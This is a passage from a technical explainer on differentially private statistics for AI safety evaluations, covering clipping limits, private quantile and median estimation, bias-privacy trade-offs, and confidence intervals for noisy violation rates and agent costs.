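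With ε = 1 for each stage, the average error in mean age was 0.10 years for Durfee's method and 0.19 years for the method that picks a gap. With ε = 0.1, the errors rose to 0.8 and 51 years. With that much noise, the second method often picked the gap above the oldest person, so its limit was typically several thousand years. On page counts with ε = 1, all the methods had nearly the same error.

Durfee warns that for heavy-tailed data, clipping at the 99th percentile can cause large bias. Setting the threshold at n or slightly above makes the search more likely to end above the highest score, but the limit then varies more.

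If the developer knows a range that contains the scores, repeatedly halving the range takes far fewer comparisons. *Instance-optimal Mean Estimation Under Differential Privacy* (2021) uses this method, with a quarter of the privacy budget for the search and the rest for the clipped mean. Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses*, found a mistake in the 2021 paper's analysis of accuracy. The search considers only whole numbers, so it cannot distinguish between scores that fall between the same two. If every log loss in a test were between 2 and 3, a limit that was off by one could put them all on the wrong side.

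Chen and colleagues use smaller steps, though each extra halving leaves less of the budget for every count. They also search for the lower and upper limits separately. This suits skewed scores such as costs, where limits at equal distances from the centre would allow for very low values that never occur. They simulated skewed, logistic and normal data with 100 to 100,000 records. With about 316 records or more, their method was more accurate than the four other private methods they tested. Those results use a different definition, Gaussian differential privacy, with a privacy parameter of 1. This corresponds to ε of about 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so the method would need more records to be as accurate at ε = 1.

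### Tuning on a separate part of the data

Google's system chooses its limits automatically because analysts cannot look at the data and often don't know what limits to set. People's devices upload encrypted records, which the system processes in secure enclaves, and analysts see only differentially private results. One example is a chart of the topics people talk about in Google's Recorder app, as classified by a language model.

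When a limit is missing, the system randomly assigns each upload to either a small tuning set or the main set. It runs a private search like Durfee's on the tuning set to estimate the 83rd percentile. It then clips the records in the main set at that value, adds noise to their totals, and publishes the noisy totals and the limit. Each upload directly affects only the search or only the totals, so both stages can use the full ε and the overall guarantee is still ε.

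Cheu and colleagues chose the 83rd percentile because it requires about the fewest records when there is only one limit to tune. They make the tuning set large enough to have a 90% chance of finding a value between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. Their search may draw up to 4,470 random numbers before it reaches the largest value the system can represent. To allow for that many draws, their formula gives a tuning set of (160/ε) × ln(4,470 × 30) records, or about 1,900 at ε = 1.

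That number is tiny for a system built to handle billions of uploads a day, but it is nearly twice the size of the whole test in the task-cost example. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so a smaller set might work in practice.

The 83rd percentile would also be a poor limit for the task costs. When costs are exponentially distributed, clipping lowers their mean by the same percentage as the percentage of tasks above the limit. Clipping the top 17% of tasks would therefore lower the mean by 17%, or $1.70, more than five times the sampling error.

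In a small test, it is generally better to split the privacy budget than to split the tasks. Suppose the developer uses a fifth of the budget or a fifth of the tasks to choose C. Searching with 200 tasks at ε = 1 is about as noisy, relative to the number of tasks, as searching with all 1,000 at ε = 0.2. The noise in the mean is also the same, because the number of tasks times ε is 800 either way. But splitting the tasks leaves only 800 for the mean, which raises the sampling error from 0.32 to 0.35. This loss would hardly matter with millions of records.

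### Balancing bias against noise

A private search still requires the developer to pick a quantile, and the best one depends on the data. Joseph and Kulesza (2026), in *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data*, instead search for the point where raising the limit further would increase the error from noise more than it would reduce the error from bias.

For a single non-negative score with Laplace noise, the calculation is short. Let k be the number of scores above C, and let E be the total amount by which they exceed it. The squared error of the clipped sum is E² + 2C²/ε². Raising C slightly reduces E at a rate of k, so the squared error is smallest when

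k × E = 2C/ε².

The developer can count k privately, but E has infinite sensitivity. Joseph and Kulesza therefore approximate E by k × C, treating the scores above the limit as if they exceeded it by C on average. C then cancels, and the developer raises the limit until about √2/ε scores remain above it.

At ε = 1, this rule clips only one or two of the 1,000 tasks and sets C at $66. The total error is 0.33, barely higher than at the best limit. Noise in the search would matter more. If it stopped the search when 11 tasks were still above the limit, C would be about $45 and the bias −$0.11, still well below the sampling error.

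Joseph and Kulesza designed the method for records with many numbers, such as the hours a person spent on each of 3,600 games. Instead of using the count k, they treat each record above the limit as an arrow of length 1, add the arrows and measure the length of the result. If the arrows point the same way, clipping lowers the same few totals and biases them heavily. A lower limit does less harm when the arrows point in different directions, because the losses are spread over many totals.

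The tests used ten datasets, most of them records of online activity, including words in Reddit comments, music plays on LastFM and Foursquare check-ins in Tokyo. Each dataset covered between 2,293 and 247,659 people. The table compares each method's mean squared error with the error at the best possible limit. Finding that limit requires looking at the private data.

| How the method chose the limit | Ratio on its best dataset | Ratio on its worst dataset |
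|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Kulesza's rule | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| The 2021 rule, with Durfee's search | 1.08 | 8.40 |
| 0.9-quantile | 1.01 | 35.65 |
| 0.95-quantile | 1.01 | 67.95 |
| 0.99-quantile | 1.01 | 136.66 |

Each fixed quantile was almost perfect on one dataset and very poor on another. The best limit for the Reddit data was near the 99th percentile. For Foursquare, it was so low that it clipped nearly everyone's data, because a higher limit would have added more noise to the total for each of the 61,858 places.

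This is strong evidence against using the same quantile for every dataset, at least when a developer publishes many totals at once. It is less informative about a single mean, since every record in those ten datasets had at least 100 numbers. Joseph and Kulesza tried four other datasets with lighter tails and between 5 and 132 numbers per record, and their rule did as well as the best alternative on those.

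### Transforming the score

Taking the logarithm of each score before averaging greatly reduces the noise that wide limits add. Suppose the developer clips the task costs to between $0.10 and $1,000. The natural logarithms of these limits are 9.21 apart, so at ε = 1 the noise in the mean logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.013, which is an error of about 1.3% when converted back to dollars. Without the logarithm, the same limits would give noise with a standard deviation of $1.41, or 14% of the mean.

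Converting the mean of the logs back to dollars is post-processing, but it gives the geometric mean rather than the ordinary mean. For exponentially distributed costs with an ordinary mean of $10, the geometric mean is $5.61, and clipping at the lower limit of $0.10 raises it by about 1%.

The ordinary and geometric means can rank models differently. Suppose one model spends $8 on every task, while another spends $1 on half the tasks and $50 on the rest. The second model's ordinary mean is $25.50, but its geometric mean is $7.07, so it would look cheaper than the first by that measure.

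The geometric mean is useful when scores vary over several orders of magnitude and readers care about ratios, such as whether a new model typically takes twice as many tokens. It is a bad choice when the total matters or when the danger comes from a few extreme runs. If 1,000 tasks cost $10 each and the cost of one rises to $10,000, the ordinary mean roughly doubles to $20, but the geometric mean rises by only 0.7%.

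Perplexity is already the geometric mean of the inverse of the probability that a model gave each correct token. Taking logarithms does not suit reward-model scores, which can be negative, because a negative number has no logarithm. A cost of 0 has no logarithm either, so the developer has to replace it with the lower limit first.

A developer can sometimes recover the ordinary mean by making an assumption about the distribution. Mahpud and Sheffet point out that taking logarithms turns a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy-tailed data, into an exponential one. In the earlier example, where the chance of a cost exceeding t was 25/t², dividing the costs by their $5 minimum and taking logarithms gives an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. The ordinary mean of the Pareto distribution is its minimum divided by 1 minus the exponential distribution's mean, which gives $5/(1 −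 0.5) = $10. The developer has to know the minimum or estimate it privately, because the lowest observed cost is too sensitive to publish directly.

Mahpud and Sheffet also show how to avoid averaging. In an exponential distribution, 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the values lie below the mean, so a private search for that quantile estimates the mean without clipping. This method relies on the distribution being exponential. For the Pareto costs, the same quantile is $8.24, but the mean is $10.

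## Using assumptions about the tail instead of fixed limits

A private search for clipping limits is easier if the developer knows roughly how the scores are distributed. Nearly all normally distributed scores lie within a few standard deviations of their mean, so a developer who knows the standard deviation σ only has to find the mean to within about σ to calculate the limits. Karwa and Vadhan used this idea in a method for normal scores with no upper or lower limit. The same approach suits other sub-Gaussian scores, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution.

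### Finding the scores, then averaging them

The simplest version requires a known σ and a number R, possibly very large, such that the mean lies between −R and R. The developer splits ε into ε₁ for the search and ε₂ for the mean, then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the range from −R to R into bins of width σ.
2. Count the scores in each bin and add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε₁ to every count, including the zeros.
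3. Pick the bin with the highest noisy count.
4. Set limits at a distance of 4σ√ln(n/α) on either side of that bin's centre, where α is a small probability of failure.
5. Clip the scores to these limits, average them, and add Laplace noise scaled to the distance between the limits, using ε₂.

Step 2 adds the usual amount of noise for a table of counts. The search works because normally distributed scores cluster around the mean. On average, the two fullest bins are the one that contains the mean and its nearer neighbour. Karwa and Vadhan show that the fullest bin's share of all the scores is at least 10 percentage points larger than that of any bin outside this pair. With enough scores, noise will almost never make a bin outside the pair appear fullest.

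The distance in step 4 grows with n because a larger test has more extreme scores, but it grows very slowly. With α = 0.01, it is 13.6σ for 1,000 scores and 17.2σ for a million.

### How many scores the method needs

Karwa and Vadhan express accuracy as the width β of an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α. For a known σ, they prove that an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm can produce such an interval. If

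n > (c₁/ε) × min{ln(R/σ), ln(1/δ)} + (c₂/ε) × ln(1/α),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, then β is at most the larger of

(σ/√n) × O(√ln(1/α)) and (σ/(εn)) × polylog(n/α).

The O leaves out a constant factor, and polylog means some power of the logarithm. The first width is that of an ordinary interval without privacy, up to the constant. The second is due to privacy. R affects only the number of scores required, and only through its logarithm.

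They also prove that no differentially private method can do much better. Any such method needs about this many scores to locate the mean to within σ, and its interval's width must be at least a constant times σ ln(1/α)/(εn), unless R is smaller than that.

Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), R must be finite. Replacing one score can fill an empty bin, and pure differential privacy rules out any output that is possible for one dataset but impossible for its neighbour, so Step 2 adds noise to empty bins too. With infinitely many empty bins, some would always get enough noise to exceed the noisy counts of the bins that contain scores.

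A better search method would not help. Suppose a pure method correctly locates the scores at least half the time, whichever of K widely separated places they are in. Replacing all n scores changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εn). So when the scores are in one place, the method must output each of the other places with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so n must be at least about ln(K/2)/ε, which is impossible for any finite test if K is infinite.

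Approximate differential privacy avoids the problem by letting the developer add noise only to bins that contain scores. A bin can be selected only if its noisy count reaches 1 + (2/ε₁) ln(2/δ). Naming a bin with a single score would reveal that the score is there, but the noisy count of such a bin reaches the threshold with a probability of only δ/4, which the δ in the guarantee covers. With ε₁ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 59 scores, so the method works for any mean if the fullest bin has comfortably more than that.

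### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 reward-model scores are normally distributed with σ = 1 and a true mean of 4.2. The developer knows σ, but knows only that the mean is between −100 and 100. They split ε = 1 equally between the search and the mean.

There are 201 bins, centred on the whole numbers. About 376 scores fall in the bin centred on 4, 285 in the bin at 5 and 197 in the bin at 3. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of 5.7, so the bin at 4 nearly always has the highest noisy count. Choosing that bin with α = 0.01 gives limits of −9.6 and 17.6. The limits are 27.1 apart, so the noise in the mean has a scale of 27.1/(1,000 × 0.5) = 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.077.

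| How the developer sets the limits | Distance between limits | Standard deviation of the noise | Total error, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prior range, all of ε for the mean | 200 | 0.283 | 0.285 |
| Karwa and Vadhan's limits, equal split | 27.1 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| Tighter limits, equal split | 10.8 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Tighter limits, a tenth of ε for the search | 10.8 | 0.017 | 0.036 |

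The search removes almost three quarters of the noise that comes from clipping to the whole range, but the remaining noise is still more than twice the sampling error of 0.032.

Much of that noise comes from constants that Karwa and Vadhan chose to simplify their proof. For 1,000 normal scores, there is a 1% chance that any lies more than 4.42σ from the mean. If the search picks one of the two fullest bins, the bin's centre is at most σ from the mean, so limits 5.42σ from the centre are wide enough. The search also needs much less than half the privacy budget in a test of this size. Using these narrower limits and spending less of the budget on the search reduces the noise to about half the sampling error.

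The advantage is far greater when the developer knows less. If the prior range were −1 million to 1 million, clipping scores to that range would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800, while the other rows of the table would barely change.

Karwa and Vadhan acknowledged that the constants in their method were a concern. Their first experiments suggested that, with samples in the thousands, keeping the confidence interval within twice its non-private width might require a different approach, not just better tuning.

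### When the spread is unknown

If the developer doesn't know σ, they can estimate it by pairing up the scores and subtracting one from the other in each pair, which removes the mean. The sizes of these differences are typically close to σ. The developer counts the differences in bins that double in width, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8, and privately picks the fullest bin. Karwa and Vadhan take four times the lower end of that bin as the estimate of σ. With high probability, this estimate is between σ and 8σ.

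The method is designed to overestimate σ, because an estimate below σ could lead to limits that cut off ordinary scores. In the example, the fullest bin is usually 1 to 2, so the estimate is 4 and the limits are four times as far apart as they need to be. The noise in the mean then has a standard deviation of 0.31, even if the extra search uses none of the privacy budget. Clipping scores to the range from −100 to 100 would give 0.28. The full method is therefore worthwhile only if the test is larger or the prior range is wider.

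Under pure differential privacy, the developer also has to state lower and upper bounds on σ. With δ > 0, they need no prior bounds on the mean or σ.

### What happens if the scores are not normal

The privacy guarantee holds even if the scores are not normally distributed. The search is differentially private for any dataset, and step 5 enforces the limits, so a score of a million counts as 17.6 in the example. A wrong assumption about the tail reduces only the accuracy of the published mean.

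The loss of accuracy can be large, because scores from safety evaluations often don't look normally distributed. The table shows the results of applying the method to 1,000 scores, with σ set to 1 and limits 13.6 above and below the centre of the winning bin. In each case, the scores are normally distributed around the values shown, except for the five at exactly 10,000.

| Scores | True mean | Typical published mean |
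|---|---|---|
| All near 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 958 near 0 and 42 near 20 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 500 near 0 and 500 near 20 | 10 | 6.8 or 13.2 |
| 995 near 4.2 and five at 10,000 | 54.2 | 4.27 |

The second row could be a harm score for a model that refuses 958 requests and complies with 42. The search finds the refusals, and clipping lowers the scores of the harmful responses from 20 to 13.6, so the published mean is about a third too low. The tighter limits from the worked example would lower the published mean further, to 0.23. If refusals and compliance are equally common, the search finds one cluster or the other at random, and two releases from the same scores could differ by 6.4.

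A mixture of two clusters is still sub-Gaussian, but with a much larger σ. In the second row, the actual standard deviation is 4.1. A developer who entered that value would avoid the clipping, but the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, slightly more than the bias caused by clipping. Publishing the share of harmful responses would be better.

The last row could be a cost measure for agents, five of which got stuck in a loop. The method removes nearly all of their effect on the result. This is useful if the five values are logging errors, but misleading if the test is meant to detect runaway agents.

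Near-duplicate items cause a different problem because the accuracy theorem assumes independent scores. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 50 originals with 20 paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of each prompt score about the same. The test then contains only about 50 independent scores, and its sampling error is 0.14 instead of 0.032. An interval based on n = 1,000 would be far too narrow.

Averaging each family of paraphrases and treating the family as one record would fix this and would also protect the family as a whole. But the fullest bin would then contain only about 19 of the 50 averages. With 201 bins and ε₁ = 0.5, the largest noise among the empty bins is typically about 20, so the search would often pick an empty bin. The developer would need a much narrower prior range or a larger ε.

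### Private medians

The median is less affected by extreme scores than the mean, and it can need much less noise. One method uses the exponential mechanism, which chooses an output at random but makes better outputs much more likely. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) defines a private median this way, and *Differentially Private Nonparametric Confidence Intervals Under Minimal Distributional Assumptions* (2025) describes a version for any quantile. The same method can choose a clipping limit by picking a gap between neighbouring scores, but here it targets the middle of the ranking, and a value k places from the middle gets a weight of e^(−εk/2).

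In the worked example with ε = 1, the chosen value is typically a couple of places from the middle of the 1,000 scores. The scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, so there are about 400 per unit near the centre, and two places is a distance of 0.005. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.007, compared with 0.017 for the best mean in the table. It adds almost nothing to the median's sampling error of 0.040.

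The exponential mechanism needs a finite range of possible outputs. Every value far above or below all the scores gets the same tiny weight, and over an infinite line these weights add up to infinity. The range can still be enormous, because the weight at the edges is about e^(−250) in a test of this size.

Avella-Medina and Brunel developed a differentially private median that needs no range for the scores but requires a positive δ. The developer proposes a distance η and counts how many scores would have to change to move the median by more than η. This count has a sensitivity of 1, so the developer can check it privately by adding noise. If the noisy count is high enough, the developer publishes the median with Laplace noise scaled to η, and otherwise publishes no figure.

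For 1,000 normal scores with a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noisy count has to exceed 30. To pass reliably, η has to be about 0.11, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.3. This is much worse than the exponential mechanism, although the noise shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n in larger tests.

All these methods need many scores near the median. If half the scores are near 0 and half near 20, Avella-Medina and Brunel's test would usually fail, so no median would be published, while the exponential mechanism would usually choose a value in the gap between the two groups.

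Medians also cannot replace a violation rate or a measure of rare, severe failures, though they suit questions about the typical response. If complying with a harmful request scores 1 and refusing scores 0, the median is 0 whether the model complies with 1% of requests or 49%. For exponentially distributed task costs with a mean of $10, the median is $6.93, and it does not change if the five most expensive tasks start costing $10,000 each. Readers also cannot multiply the median by the number of tasks to get the total cost.

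### Several measures at once, and unequal protection

Later work extended these methods to items with several scores each, such as an agent's cost, running time and token use. If the developer knows how the measures vary together, they can rescale them and treat each one separately. Otherwise, they have to learn this privately, because noise large enough for the most variable combination of measures would hide the information in the others. *A Private and Computationally-Efficient Estimator for Unbounded Gaussians* (Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues, 2021) gave a method that does this for any normal distribution, without prior limits and in a feasible amount of computing time. Two other groups published comparable methods at about the same time.

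*Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation* (Brown, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer who wants only the means doesn't need to learn the data's shape. One of its methods adds noise with the same shape as the data, after preparing the data to make this safe. Another extends the exponential mechanism for medians to several dimensions. This second method needs close to the fewest records possible, but it takes too much computation to be practical and estimates the mean only if the distribution is symmetric.

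*Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation* (Ramsay, 2026) offers a simpler procedure called the balloon mean. The developer clips the records to a ball, takes a noisy mean, centres a new ball on that mean, and privately enlarges it until it contains a chosen share of the records. Repeating this a few times largely corrects a poor starting guess, as long as the first ball contains the true mean. If 5% of the records are corrupted, choosing a share below 95% stops them from stretching the ball. Ramsay's accuracy theorem assumes a distribution that is symmetric about its centre, so it does not cover skewed measures such as cost.

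Some items may also need more protection than others. Dong and Ge studied normal scores where every record has its own ε. With the values sorted from smallest to largest, they proved that the best achievable error, up to logarithmic factors, is the largest value over k of

σ / (ε₁ + … + ε_k + √(n − k)).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are hazardous and need ε = 0.01, while the rest need only ε = 1. The formula gives an error of 0.032σ, about the same as the sampling error. Protecting every prompt at ε = 0.01 would raise the error to 0.1σ. A prompt's ε may itself be sensitive, because a very small value marks the prompt as hazardous. Dong and Ge also have a method that hides these values. The same error formula applies, but the method needs a larger test.

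If the unit of protection is a user who contributed several conversations, heavy tails add further error. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error that includes a separate term for heavy tails. With 100 users, ten conversations each and ε = 1, this term is about as large as the sampling error if the developer can assume only a limit on the variance.

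### The trade-off between bias, error and privacy

Clipping causes bias whenever it cuts more from one tail than the other. A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, considered all distributions with a variance of at most 1. They proved that if a differentially private estimate of the mean has a bias of at most β for every such distribution, its mean squared error for some of them must be at least a constant times

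1/n + β² + 1/(n²ε²β²).

The 1/n term is the sampling error, which exists even without privacy, and β² appears because squared error includes squared bias. The last term is the error added by privacy, and it grows as the permitted bias shrinks. The result holds when β is small and δ is far below β⁴ε², which is 10⁻⁸ for β = 0.01 and ε = 1. For larger δ, the last term is smaller.

The noisy clipped mean achieves the same error up to a constant. To keep the bias below β for every distribution with variance 1, the clipping limits have to be roughly 1/β from the mean, so the noise is roughly 1/(nεβ).

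A rare, extreme score shows why other methods face the same problem. Suppose each of 1,000 scores has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0. The mean is 0.01 and the variance is about 1. About nine tests in ten contain no score of 100, and a method that ignores such a score when it does occur has a bias of −0.01. An unbiased method has to raise its output by about 100/1,000 = 0.1 when one occurs. But differential privacy requires hiding the effect of any single score, so at ε = 1 the noise must also be around 0.1, which is three times the sampling error of 0.032.

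The general proof uses fingerprinting. Suppose each score is a large number v with probability p, and 0 otherwise. If p rises, the true mean rises, and an estimate with little bias has to rise with it. The estimate depends on p only through the scores, so it has to be correlated with them, and its correlations with all n scores must add up to a certain total. Differential privacy limits each correlation to roughly ε × p × the typical error of the estimate, because replacing a score with a fresh one barely changes the output. If ε and p are small, the correlations can reach that total only if the error is large.

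The permitted bias β determines how small p can be. An estimate with this bias need not reflect changes in the mean smaller than about β, so the proof works only if v and p produce larger changes. With a variance of 1, p must be at least about β², which leads to an error of about 1/(nεβ).

Kamath and colleagues also use averaging to prove that a private estimate cannot have both very little bias and very little error. If one did, a developer could run it on many separate batches of shuffled data and average the results. Averaging would remove most of the noise, and shuffling would strengthen the privacy guarantee, so the average would be more accurate than an earlier theorem allows.

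These theorems describe how the error grows, and say little about its exact size in a small test. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1, the explicit constants that Kamath and colleagues prove raise the minimum error above the sampling error only for a bias below about 0.00006. But the trade-off also appears at ordinary sizes. They repeatedly drew 500 salaries from a public list of 259,043 University of California employees, and found the upper clipping limit that gave the smallest total error:

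| ε | Best upper limit | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $51,020 | $14,909 | $20,733 |
| 0.1 | $167,347 | $2,565 | $5,587 |
| 1 | $299,184 | $708 | $2,448 |
| 4 | $376,735 | $349 | $2,309 |

At ε = 1, bias makes up little of the error in a single release, but it matters more when readers combine releases. If they averaged 100 independent releases of this kind, the random error would fall from $2,343 to about $234, but the bias would still be $708.

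Lighter tails make the trade-off less severe. If the fourth power of a score's distance from the mean averages at most 1, halving the bias raises the noise by only about 26%.

### Symmetric scores, and a limit on pure differential privacy

If scores are symmetric about their mean, clipping them at equal distances on either side of it causes no bias. But the developer doesn't know the mean, and an error in locating it can cause bias. Karwa and Vadhan's method has this flaw because it centres the limits on a bin, and the bins have fixed centres. In the worked example, the bins are centred on whole numbers, so the limits are centred on 4 even though the mean is 4.2.

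Kamath and colleagues fix this by shifting all the bins by the same random amount. They also use separate items to search for the limits and to compute the mean, so errors in the search are independent of the scores being clipped. The limits are then equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors cancel on average. If no bin has enough scores, a fallback keeps the estimate unbiased, but with much more variance.

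Across repeated samples of 400 from a nearly symmetric dataset of adolescents' heights, the bias was 0.030 inches with fixed bins and 0.0045 inches with random ones. For normal scores with a mean that is not too large, the new method's error scales with n and ε as Karwa and Vadhan's does, up to logarithmic factors. But costs, running times and log losses are usually skewed, so few evaluation measures qualify for this exception.

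The unbiased method needs δ > 0. Kamath and colleagues proved that under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), no estimate with a finite average error can be exactly unbiased. This holds even if the scores are known to be normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate has to be unbiased only for means between, say, 4 and 5.

The proof uses the fact that replacing all n scores can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εn), so the average output has a finite limit that holds for every dataset. When scores are normally distributed, the average output is also such a smooth function of the true mean that its values between 4 and 5 determine its values everywhere. If it equals the true mean in that interval, it must equal the true mean everywhere, which is impossible because the true mean can be far above the limit.

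The theorem does not contradict the use of Laplace noise for pass/fail scores, where the noisy mean satisfies pure differential privacy and is unbiased. A violation rate cannot go above 1, so it never has to exceed such a limit. The theorem also matters little for scores that really are normal. In the worked example, the limits are more than 13 standard deviations from the mean, and the bias from clipping is far too small to measure.

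## Reporting the noisy score and releasing again from the same test set

Suppose a developer adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the violation rate from the 1,000-prompt test and publishes the result, 4.2%. How far this could be from the truth depends on which rate the reader wants to know, and *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* distinguishes two. The first is the model's exact rate on these 1,000 prompts, which differs from the published figure only by the noise. The second is the rate on all the requests that the prompts represent, where sampling error matters too.

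### An interval for each question

With a noise scale of 0.001, the 95% interval for the exact rate on the 1,000 prompts is 3.9% to 4.5%. For the rate on all such requests, the published figure could be off in either direction by about

1.96 × √(s²/n + 2(b − a)²/(nε)²),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The first term under the root is the variance due to sampling, and the second is the variance of the Laplace noise. For pass/fail scores s² is p(1 − p), where p is the violation rate, so the published rate is enough to estimate it. The result is 1.3 percentage points, for an interval of 2.9% to 5.5%.

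This calculation is post-processing, so it uses none of the privacy budget. Readers can do it themselves if the developer states n, ε and the type of noise. Stating them is safe because the privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker knows them.

The formula treats the total error as normally distributed, which works badly in small tests. For a category of 50 prompts with a published rate of 4.2%, it gives an interval of −3.7% to 12.1%, which includes impossible negative rates. A better method is to calculate, for each possible true rate, how often it would produce a noisy figure at least as extreme as the published one, and keep the rates for which this is not too rare. That gives an interval of 0% to about 15%.

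Noise can also push a published rate below zero. The developer should publish the negative number anyway, because rounding it up to 0 would make the average of many such rates too high.

### Is 4.2% below a 5% threshold?

Suppose a company has promised not to deploy a model whose violation rate is 5% or more. If the promise is about these 1,000 prompts, a published 4.2% is strong evidence that the model passes. A failing model could get this result only if the noise lowered its rate by at least eight times the noise scale, which happens about once in 6,000 releases.

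If the promise is about requests in general, the test does not establish whether the developer kept it. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would get a published figure of 4.2% or lower about 13% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the developer would need a published figure of 3.8% or lower. The cutoff would be 3.9% without privacy noise, so the main problem is that the test has too few prompts. A published 4.2% would be low enough in a test of about 2,050 prompts, or 2,010 without noise.

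The company's policy has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 93% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4.2% would pass only 29%. If the policy instead blocks a model only when the evidence shows that its rate is above 5%, nearly every model with a rate of 4.2% would pass, and so would most models with a rate slightly above 5%.

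The decision to deploy a model can leak information. Suppose the company deploys only if the exact violation rate is below 5%, and outsiders can see whether it does. Out of 1,000 scores, it would deploy with 49 violations but not with 50, so someone who knows the other 999 scores could learn the last one. This decision rule is not differentially private for any finite ε. The same problem arises if a developer looks at the exact score before deciding whether to publish a noisy one. If the company bases the decision on the noisy score instead, the decision is post-processing and reveals nothing beyond what that score already does.

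### Intervals for clipped scores

Scores without natural limits need a more complicated interval. For example, the developer might clip costs at $50 for the 1,000 agent tasks, whose costs are exponentially distributed and average $10.

The mean no longer determines the standard deviation s. For scores between a and b with mean m, s² is at most (m − a)(b − m), and equals it only when every score is either a or b, as with pass/fail scores. Using this bound uses no privacy budget, but here it gives a standard deviation of about $20 when the true value is $9.66, so the interval would be about twice as wide as necessary.

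The developer can instead use part of the privacy budget to publish a noisy variance. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* proves that the variance's sensitivity is (b − a)²/n, which here is 2.5. Suppose the developer uses ε = 0.6 for the clipped mean, 0.2 for the variance and 0.2 for the number of tasks that cost more than $50, and publishes $9.90, 93 and 7 respectively. The formula then gives a margin of ±$0.64.

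A noisy variance is too low half the time, and the interval is then too narrow, as Covington, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy*. Adding 2.3 times the noise scale to the noisy variance makes it high enough 95% of the time. This increases the margin to $0.72 and gives an interval of $9.18 to $10.62.

This interval is for the mean of the clipped costs. The ordinary mean is higher by the share of tasks above $50 times their average excess. Suppose a spending cap stops every run at $200, so no excess can be more than $150. After allowing for noise and sampling error in the count of 7, the share could be as high as about 2%, so clipping could have lowered the mean by up to $3. The interval for the ordinary mean is therefore $9.18 to $13.62. Each of its three parts can fail 5% of the time, so the overall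 confidence is at least 85%. A developer who wanted 95% would have to widen every part.

An interval this conservative loses the precision gained by clipping. The noise in the share of costs above $50, multiplied by $150, is larger than the noise the developer would have needed to add to publish the mean with a limit of $200. Clipping at $50 is worthwhile only if the developer is willing to make an assumption about the tail. If the costs above $50 exceed it by $10 on average, as they do in an exponential distribution, the correction shrinks from $3 to $0.20.

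Without a spending cap or an assumption about the tail, the interval for the unclipped mean has no upper end, because one task in a million could cost any amount and the test would almost certainly miss it. This is also true of exact scores. The developer can still give a valid interval for the clipped mean, as long as the report labels it as the clipped mean and states the clipping limit.

### What practical methods achieve

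A fixed clipping limit makes intervals miss the true mean more often in larger tests, because the bias stays the same while the interval shrinks around the wrong value. With a limit of $50, which affects fewer than one task in 100, the usual 95% interval contains the true mean about 94% of the time with 1,000 tasks but only about 40% of the time with 100,000.

Covington and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated regression. They fitted a line to data with a known slope, clipped the highest outcomes and repeated this 10,000 times without adding any privacy noise. About half of the 95% intervals missed the true slope when they clipped 0.1% of the outcomes, and all of them missed when they clipped 1%. They call this "silent failure" because the result looks precise and the reader can't tell from it that anything is wrong. Limits that are too wide are easier to notice because they make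 the result visibly noisy.

Their own method is meant for analysts who can set only very wide limits. It splits the data into k parts, estimates the result and its sampling variation from each part, and averages the estimates privately, tightening the limits in several steps. In a regression with 500,000 records, its average error was 14.8 with the tightest possible limits and 18.1 with limits 1,000 times as wide. The same change raised a leading rival's error from 10.3 to about 20,500.

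But the privacy noise depends on k, which was at least 500 in these experiments, and each part has to be large enough to give a good estimate. Covington and colleagues mostly used between 100,000 and a million records, far more than a typical safety test has. Even with a million records, the method failed when the inputs were rare yes/no features, because the estimates from the parts were not centred on the right value.

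Evans and colleagues had earlier used tight limits and tried to correct the resulting bias. Their method splits the data in the same way, uses half the privacy budget to estimate how many of the parts' results the limits clipped, and adjusts the average accordingly. In Covington and colleagues' tests, it worked well when the limits clipped 10% of these results, but not when they clipped 40%.

The methods in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* suit smaller tests, provided the scores are normally distributed. The best one privately estimates the 35th and 65th percentiles, takes their midpoint as the mean, and calculates the standard deviation from the distance between them. It then simulates many datasets with that mean and standard deviation, runs the whole private procedure on each, and sets the interval's width from the spread of the results. The simulation does not use the real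 data, so it is post-processing, and the interval accounts for both sampling error and privacy noise.

In one comparison, with 2,782 records, ε = 0.1 and limits 32 standard deviations from the mean, this interval was 2.43 times as wide as one without privacy, while the best earlier method's was 37.10 times as wide. The new intervals contained the true mean about as often as they should. Those from Karwa and Vadhan's method were too wide, so they contained it more often than necessary. The percentile method works best with more than about 100/ε records, which is 100 at ε = 1. With fewer records, adding noise to the mean and the average deviation gave narrower intervals.

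The estimate of the mean depends heavily on the assumption of normality. For the exponential task costs, the percentile method would put a narrow interval around a midpoint of about $7.40, when the true mean is $10.

### When clipping hides the worst results

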